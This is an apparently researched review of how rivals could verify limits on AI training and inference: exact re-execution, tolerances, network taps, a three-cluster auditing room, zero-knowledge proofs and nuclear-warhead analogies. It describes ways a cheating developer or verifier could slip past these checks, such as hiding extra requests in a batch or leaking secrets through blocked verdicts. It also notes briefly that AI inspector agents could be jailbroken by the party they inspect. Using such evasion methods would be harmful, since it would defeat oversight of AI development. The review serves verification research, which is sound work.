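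Even a fully explained computation can break the rules, so the two sides need a definition of permitted work that they can check without reading the developer's code. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes a property called compartmentalization and argues that inference naturally has it and frontier training can't have it. Inference consists of many small jobs that each need only a fixed model and one customer's text, whereas every step of a training run builds on the steps before it. The paper also introduces protocols for checking whether a data centre's work is compartmentalized.

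### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the grouping depends on the chip, the software and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). A tiny difference in rounding can occasionally change which token the model picks, and every later token may then be different.

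These differences are rarely random. Cankaya ran several language models on Nvidia chips with two common inference programs. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results, even on different cards of the same model, when the chip model, software, number format, division of work among chips and batch size stayed the same. The exceptions came from software that adds partial results in whatever order they finish, which he found only with some language models stored as low-precision integers. Switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed the language model's intermediate values by 1–5%.

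*Signed but Steerable* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that convert text to lists of numbers for searching. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered 32-bit results by about 10⁻⁷ and 16-bit results by about 10⁻⁴. One 8-bit format produced changes of up to 0.03 that depended on the other inputs in the batch, whereas in Cankaya's experiments only the number of other requests mattered, never their content. A developer using this 8-bit format would therefore have to record whole batches, not just their size.

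Cankaya argues that, for most of the software he tested, exact re-execution requires the developer to log five things: the chip model, the weights, the division of work among chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and logging it adds one number to the record of each pass through the model. The verifier doesn't need the same chip, because Cankaya's emulator runs on ordinary processors and imitates every rounding step of an Nvidia chip. In one part of a language model with 4 billion weights, the emulator correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values that he compared.

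The experiments covered only inference on Nvidia chips. The backward pass of training often uses software that adds results in the order they finish, so a re-run may not match even under identical conditions. Other software adds them in a fixed order, and Cankaya says frontier developers already prefer it because it makes training more stable. But he has not shown that a verifier can reproduce a training run bit for bit.

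Developers could also avoid rounding differences altogether by computing with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) does this and gets identical results from ordinary processors and graphics chips. But it does not claim to match the speed of optimised floating-point software, and a commercial service would probably accept only a small slowdown.

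### The room that a tolerance leaves

A verifier that can't reproduce results exactly has to accept small differences. Let δ be the difference between the record and the re-run, and let the verifier accept the record if

δ ≤ τ

where τ is the tolerance. A wider tolerance produces fewer false alarms but gives a cheater more room. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an audit of 3,000 honest records would produce about 30 alarms. At 0.01%, most audits would produce none. But if the tolerance lets half of the false records pass, the verifier needs about 6,000 checks to do the work of 3,000.

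A cheater can use the tolerance to hide extra computation as well as messages. Suppose the developer declares a batch of 64 requests but processes 65. The extra request affects the 64 declared answers only through rounding, so a tolerant check passes them all. The chip has then done about 1.5% more inference than the developer declared.

An exact check would often catch this, because the answers carry the rounding pattern of a batch of 65. But in Cankaya's experiments, neighbouring batch sizes sometimes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

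Some developers already use software that gives the same result for every batch size. This makes honest records easier to check but also removes the evidence that an extra request would leave. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check. That would favour detection over convenience, and the verifier would have to update its emulator for each new version of the software.

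### Fault or fraud

Even an exact mismatch doesn't show who or what caused it. The table lists some possible causes and the patterns investigators might expect from each.

| Cause | Likely pattern |
|---|---|
| Fault in the checking computer | The mismatch disappears on another computer |
| Faulty chip or cosmic ray in the data centre | One isolated mismatch, or several from the same chip |
| Wrong batch size in the developer's log | The record matches exactly with a different batch size |
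| Undeclared request in the batch | The record matches exactly with a different batch size |
| Different model or altered software | Similar mismatches wherever the developer used it |

A careless logging error and a deliberately hidden request could produce the same evidence. To tell them apart, investigators might look for the missing request in the tapped traffic, check how often the error occurs, or inspect the server. Each step would reveal more about the developer's business, so the developer has a legitimate reason to resist a long investigation.

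If a is the probability that an investigation blames the developer for a real violation, the condition for deterrence becomes P × a × L > G. With a 95% chance of detection but only a 10% chance of blame, the loss has to be more than ten times the gain. Deterrence is then about as weak as it would be if 100 records were checked instead of 3,000.

An agreement could excuse a small share of mismatches as faults, but a cheater could then falsify that share without penalty. For the company's 30,000 chips, an allowance of 0.01% would cover 3.8 × 10²² operations a year, which is harmless even under a limit of 10²⁴. An allowance of 1% would cover nearly four times that limit. The two sides would therefore need to know the rate of genuine faults fairly precisely before setting the allowance.

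Cankaya wants them to measure it in trials. He compares the danger of overreacting to ambiguous technical evidence with the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. But he leaves open what his step-by-step investigation would involve, which he considers a partly political question.

### Pilots

The most direct pilot is at Amodo Design, the engineering firm that tested memory wipes. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is building a system with network taps and re-execution on a rack of H200s. The system uses DiFR, a method for comparing a re-run with the original run when the numbers vary slightly. Rinberg and colleagues report that DiFR can distinguish a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original model almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Amodo has not given results for the complete system.

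The tap with duplicate processors is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software that handled 39 megabits a second, about 2,500 times too slow for a typical 100-gigabit link. Other researchers have run packet filters at 100 gigabits a second on a reprogrammed network switch. Cankaya would prefer a filter built into fixed circuits, which are harder to attack, but nobody has made one. He and his colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

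Even with a working tap, verifiers would still have to deal with ordinary traffic that no model produced, such as remote logins and software updates. Cankaya doesn't know how much of this traffic a developer could make reproducible, or what compromises that would require. Amodo is also testing whether fibre splitters work reliably on the faster cables inside a data centre. If they do, taps could sample the gradients that chips exchange during training as well as the text that leaves the building.

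## Examining secret evidence without a jointly trusted computer

A hash fixes the content of the developer's record, but a computer has to read the record to check it. When the verifier challenges the chatbot's answer about the recipe, that computer must load the customer's request, the answer and the model's weights, all unencrypted. If the developer supplied the computer, it could program it to approve every record, while a verifier could program its own to leak the weights. Buying the computer from a third country wouldn't solve this problem, because each side could suspect the other of tampering with it.

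### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear arms control has the same problem. Earlier treaties dealt mainly with missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Nuclear Science* reports that negotiators have not yet tackled verifying warheads, partly because it might expose classified information. An inspector can tell a real warhead from a dummy by its radiation, but detailed radiation measurements also reveal a lot about the warhead's design.

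One remedy is an information barrier, an electronic device that sits between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the full measurement and shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light. Cankaya describes two such systems. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect, while TRIS uses custom hardware that performs a single operation on a compressed radiation spectrum.

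The barrier still holds the secret, so both sides have to trust it. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that the inspector could siphon off sensitive data, and the weapon's owner could tamper with the device to pass off a harmless object as a warhead. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, adds that barriers make inspection systems much more complex and harder to certify. According to Cankaya, researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He cites a review that found no accepted way to prove an electronic system free of vulnerabilities.

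In 2014 the same three researchers published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which describes an inspection that never measures the secret, so its results contain no secret to hide. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a way of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace such proofs to the cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s.

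Physics World compares the inspection to a game of marbles. Suppose Alice has two cups of 30 marbles each and wants to prove to Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing it. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. This gives him evidence that the cups matched, but he doesn't learn how many marbles they held. If one cup had held only 20, Alice could have put 80 marbles in one bucket to compensate, but there would have been an even chance that Bob emptied the other cup into that bucket and found unequal totals.

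In the real inspection, the cups are a reference warhead and the item under test, and the marbles are neutrons that pass through them into arrays of detectors. The host secretly preloads the arrays with a "negative" of the reference warhead's image. The inspector chooses at random which array goes with which item. If the items are identical, each image and its negative add up to the same agreed count everywhere, and the inspector sees a blank picture. The chance of exposing a fake in r rounds is

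P = 1 − (1/2)ʳ

or 50% after one round and more than 95% after five, in line with the figures that Glaser and Goldston (2015) give. Their images came from simulations. A team led by Sébastien Philippe later showed that it could compare objects without revealing sensitive information, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*.

The method shows only that an item matches the reference, so the inspector needs some other reason to believe that the reference is a real warhead. It also works only because neutron counts can be added together, whereas repeating an AI computation requires the actual numbers. Cankaya's "plan A" is therefore to let computers read those numbers in a closely controlled room. His "plan B" is to use a zero-knowledge proof about the computation, once such proofs take little enough computing power.

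### A room with three computers

The room in Cankaya's plan A, called the auditing environment, is inside the developer's data centre and connects to other networks only through the links described below. It contains at least three small clusters of computers. The developer, the verifier and a third party each trust a different cluster, and the clusters have different suppliers, hardware and software. An audit has five steps.

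1. The verifier sends in the hashes it wants to check through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser. The developer uses fibre splitters to watch for any light travelling the wrong way.
2. The developer supplies the matching records, the manifest and the technical details of the computation. Splitters give all three clusters identical copies.
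3. Each cluster separately checks the records against the hashes, repeats the computation and tests whether the rules allowed it.
4. The clusters compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room, and the two sides investigate.
5. The agreed verdict leaves through a resending device like the one for the tap's hashes. It converts the light to an electrical signal and back, which removes any hidden message, and the verifier's cluster again checks a copy of what it sends.

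With this arrangement, each side has to trust only its own cluster. The developer's cluster rejects any verdict that contains stolen data, and the verifier's rejects any that passes a false record. When those two disagree, the third cluster helps show which is at fault. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, but mainly to guard against breakdowns rather than attacks.

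### Keeping the answer from the computer that repeats the work

A government can probably build a simple circuit that it fully trusts, but few can build a fast AI chip. A Chinese verifier might have to repeat the computation on Nvidia hardware, which it would not trust even inside its own cluster. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into a small trusted computer, the "instructor", and a fast untrusted one, the "executor". The instructor handles the evidence and gives the heavy computation to the executor.

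The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the recorded answer. Otherwise, an executor sabotaged to help the developer could return that answer without running the model. The instructor then compares the executor's answer with the recorded one. This task is simple enough for engineers to verify mathematically that the instructor does it correctly. In TrustGuard, a related system that checks the output of an untrusted processor, the trusted part took only 3,543 lines of hardware code.

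This works only if the executor doesn't know the expected result, which may be hard to ensure. The developer supplies the inputs and could hide the expected answer in an unused part of a file. Also, the fastest way to check a chatbot's answer is to feed the whole answer through the model at once, which reveals it to the executor. In that case, the instructor has to withhold something else. Cankaya's example is a set of the model's intermediate values, which the developer would have to record during the original run.

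### Whether the assumptions hold

Both sides can probably inspect the optical parts, such as the splitters. If they keep spares ready, they can also send any part to a laboratory at short notice. But an electronic device has to produce each signal before a splitter can copy it, and Cankaya has not settled who would build the device that feeds data into the room. He also leaves open how to install and power the computers securely.

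It is less certain that the clusters share no flaw. A cheating developer could slip a malicious file into its records, hoping to take over every computer that opens it. The developer's own cluster will cooperate, so the file has to defeat only the other two. If each of those has an independent 1% chance of being vulnerable, both will fail one time in 10,000. If they also share software with a 0.1% chance of a fatal flaw, the risk is about 11 times as high.

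Existing prototypes have used little variety of hardware. SAFER PATH, an earlier system for cross-checking untrusted processors, was intended for different types of processor but was tested with 30 identical cores on one chip. Verde, which compares the outputs of language models, ran on several kinds of card, all made by Nvidia. An auditing environment would also need three teams to find independent ways to reproduce the rounding of the developer's chips exactly. If all three started from Cankaya's emulator, they would inherit the same bugs.

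The room also needs much better physical protection than the rest of the data centre. The defences in MIRI's survey would still let a few thousand bits a second escape from each group of racks, which is tolerable when the aim is to stop the developer from moving a large model. In the auditing environment, the verifier's own machines handle the weights, and at that rate they could leak a 256-bit encryption key in a fraction of a second. Cankaya accepts that even a few bits could matter here, but points out that the environment might fit in three racks, which would be more practical to guard with extreme care than a whole data centre. But a developer with dozens of sites would either need a room at each one, any of which could leak, or have to send its secrets to a shared room.

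The last assumption is that a verdict can be too short to hide anything. After a clean audit, the verifier learns from the returned list of hashes only that those records passed. A verdict that identifies suspicious records reveals more. If it can flag any combination of 3,000 records, it can carry up to 3,000 bits.

Comparing verdicts doesn't protect the developer from a malicious screening program. Suppose the verifier supplies one that flags a record whenever a certain bit of the weights is 1. All three clusters would run it correctly and agree on the result, which would reveal the bit. Cankaya's instructor can therefore check that both sides have signed a program before running it. This should work for a short program that counts operations. But the rules may also forbid particular uses of a model, and Cankaya expects AI "inspector agents" to judge those. The developer could not predict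 an agent's response to every record by examining its billions of weights.

Scher and Thiergart think AI systems that read secret data and report only a harmless conclusion could be ready in one to four years. They warn that models capable enough for this work may not be trustworthy, and would need to resist jailbreaks better than current models do. Jailbreaks are a greater danger here because the inspected party writes much of what the AI agent reads. Agentic Witnessing, a system that Cankaya cites, limits the agent to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. This caps leakage at two bits per question, but a verifier allowed 128 questions might still obtain an encryption key.

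### A blocked verdict can carry a message

Requiring the verdicts to agree before one is released creates another leak. The verifier's cluster has read the plaintext and can give a wrong verdict on purpose. The verdicts then differ, so nothing leaves the room, and the verifier learns one bit from the missing verdict. By choosing which verdicts to block, the cluster could gradually transmit a secret.

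Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a permitted rate of faults and treat any higher rate as suspicious. If the room issues n verdicts and the cap is two faults, there are 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 possible patterns of success and failure. Each additional fault allowed adds a term to this sum. By the earlier rule for counting possible reports, the leakage is at most the base-2 logarithm of the sum. The table shows this limit for one verdict a day.

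| Faults permitted in a year | Ceiling, bits a year | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 365 | 256 days |
| 21 | 113 | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 23 | 11 years |

A strict cap would protect the developer well, but honest equipment might exceed it. Chips sometimes give a wrong result without warning, which is called silent data corruption. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. At those rates, an auditing environment with 24 AI chips working all year would have between 2 and 21 events. Repeating a failed audit would clear up most of them, but it would also give a dishonest cluster another chance to send a bit. Cankaya leaves open how much leakage from failures and retries would be acceptable.

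The room could instead release any verdict that at least two of the three clusters output. No single cluster could then block a verdict, so this particular signal would disappear. However, the developer's and third party's clusters could together outvote the verifier's, so the verifier would have to trust a computer it doesn't control.

### Proofs that reveal nothing else

With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer's own computers read the plaintext and produce a short mathematical proof, and the verifier checks it on any computer it trusts. There is no shared room and no verifier's device that could leak secrets by failing. Formally, the developer proves that it knows private data w for which

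C(x, w) = y

where C is a public computation, x a public input and y a public output. For a chatbot, C could be a pass through the model and w the weights.

A proof can be much cheaper to check than the original work. Suppose the developer claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, gives C, and that each table has n rows and n columns. Repeating the multiplication takes n³ small multiplications. The verifier can instead pick a random column of numbers r and check that

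A(Br) = Cr

which takes only 3n². If n is 16,384, as in some layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the check is about 5,500 times cheaper, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. Zero-knowledge systems apply related tests to hashed values, so the verifier never sees the tables.

The test requires exact arithmetic. With floating-point numbers, the two sides of the equation round differently, so an honest result can fail. Existing systems therefore convert the model to whole numbers and prove a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. The conversion barely affects the model's quality, but it can change individual tokens, so the verifier again has to allow a tolerance that a cheater could exploit.

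Producing a proof takes far more computation than checking it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) collects the following reported figures, which are only roughly comparable because they come from different hardware and security settings.

| What the proof covers | Size of model, in weights | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 seconds on one A100 |
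| Generating text | 124 million to 270 million | One minute for 86–174 tokens |
| One LoRA training step | 3 billion to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds, about 1,000 times the step itself |
| Generating text (a vendor's unreviewed claim) | 31 billion | One second for 53 tokens on one H100 |

AI chips are fast because they use 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while proofs use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. A proof must also account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues cite a LoRA step on a model with 7 billion weights that required 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. It fitted on an 80-gigabyte card only because the software handled one layer at a time.

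Random sampling makes these computing demands manageable for inference. At 803 seconds per proof, 28 A100s could produce 3,000 proofs in a day, which would give a 95% chance of exposing a developer that falsified 0.1% of its records. Based on the trend in smaller models, Cankaya assumes that checking a model 100 times larger would take ten times as much computation. That would still require only about 280 chips for a day, which the company with 30,000 could spare. The vendor's system would need much less computation if the vendor's claim is correct.

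A method that hides the weights may still expose the model's architecture, because the public computation usually contains it. The developer may want to protect the architecture as much as the weights. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training do not hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) hides the training examples, the gradients and the optimizer's state, but reveals hashes, the agreed limits and whether the training met the stated policy. Researchers have also hidden the architecture, but according to Cankaya they did so for a type of network mostly used for images.

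Rules that depend on human judgement are a more basic problem. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies computations that consult an outside source, such as a person or a laboratory experiment. It shows that, in a standard theoretical model, zero-knowledge proofs can't exist for all such computations, even if both sides have far more time than the computation took. Such proofs become possible if the source signs each answer. A treaty could appoint experts to sign their judgements on whether a use was forbidden, but those experts would have to see the customer's text.

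### A blueprint for proving a frontier training run

The first proofs of training covered small networks. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it calls the first zero-knowledge proof of deep-learning training. Proving large training runs remained impractical, and Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that it would multiply the cost of a run by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that checking random samples could bring the developer's extra cost below 10%. They have designed such a system but have not built it.

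1. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights.
2. During training, its chips hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step, and network taps hash the traffic between servers.
3. The verifier commits to a secret random number before training and reveals it only after the hashes are final. This number determines which steps, layers and values it will check.
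4. The developer repeats each chosen step on ordinary chips and gives the results to the proof software. The software confirms that they match the hashes and recalculates a random sample of them.

In a thorough check, the software recalculates 4,605 values from each ordinary matrix multiplication. If 1% of the values are wrong, it misses them all with a probability of

(1 − 0.01)⁴⁶⁰⁵ ≈ 10⁻²⁰

The software also checks the chips' actual floating-point arithmetic by writing every rounding step as whole-number equations. At the speed Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume, proving one step of Llama 3.1 405B without sampling would take 1,024 graphics chips about 170 years. With sampling, it would take about seven hours and cost about $14,000. The training procedure stays private, so the verifier learns little about the architecture beyond the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

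For a training run that costs $100 million, they expect these additional costs:

| Cost | Share of budget | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the training exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a model with 7 billion weights and eight H100s |
| Hashing the intermediate values | 0.5–1.5% | Estimate |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | Estimate |
| Producing the proofs | About 0.33% | Estimate |

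The proofs are cheap in this estimate partly because the audit includes only ten complete steps, along with about 10,600 narrower checks. Sampling 1,000 complete steps would give a much stronger guarantee. The researchers calculate that if 1% of the steps were false, such an audit would have about a 4 in 100,000 chance of missing them all. But they estimate that these 1,000 random challenges would cost up to $14 million, or 14% of the budget.

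Even that audit would have only a 1% chance of finding a single false step among 100,000. If the company's declared run had that many steps, each would account for only 6 × 10²⁰ operations, so missing one would hardly matter for a limit on computation, though it could matter for a rule about which data the model may be trained on.

A check on the size of the run alone could be much cheaper. A model that is wider than declared has weights in places that don't fit the commitment, and extra training steps show up as extra exchanges between servers. If the developer used α times as much data as it declared, Q random checks of the training inputs would expose it with probability

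P = 1 − α^(−Q)

Suppose the company declared a run of 6 × 10²⁵ operations but used enough extra data to reach the 10²⁶ limit, so that α is 1.67. Nine checks would then catch the false declaration about 99% of the time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such an audit would cost $15,000–25,000.

They sketch a mathematical argument that a false run is unlikely to pass if the hashes and proof software are secure and the tap is honest. They do not address a compromised tap or one that colludes with the developer. Cankaya's tap with duplicate processors addresses that problem, but it is also still a design. The training must also be exactly repeatable. The measured slowdown applies to one way of dividing a model among chips, and another common method currently lacks fast software that gives repeatable results.

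The blueprint covers only the first stage of training, for models that use all their weights on every token. It leaves out mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, which are much of how developers now build their best models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 unsolved problems and consider the backward pass the riskiest. Nobody has yet proved a backward pass for a complete language model in the chips' own floating-point arithmetic, even for a model with a million weights. A fundamental obstacle to doing so would force them to redesign the system. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, which seems optimistic given how much depends on proving the backward pass.

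### Work that never enters the proof

A perfect proof of the declared run doesn't show that the developer's chips did nothing else. The taps in the blueprint would record extra exchanges between servers, but they wouldn't capture traffic inside a server. This gap is small for any single server, since one with eight H100s running at 40% of peak would need about ten years to perform 10²⁴ operations. But if a developer found a route around the taps, it could run separate parts of a covert job on thousands of servers and occasionally combine the results. The auditing environment has the same limitation, so both approaches still depend on the memory wipes, barriers and accounting of chip time described earlier.

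Neither approach covers a data centre that the verifier doesn't know about. Cankaya's draft claimed that the two sides don't need chips they both trust. A reader objected that they would at least need a chip-tracking system they both trust, because a government colluding with its own companies could build secret data centres. Cankaya agreed that the problem was very important but said that it lay outside his design and that the solutions were more political than technical. This is reasonable for a paper about monitored sites, but it means that the design protects the verifier from such collusion only at declared sites. The warhead protocol has a similar gap, since it can test the warheads that a country presents for inspection but can't count the ones it has hidden.
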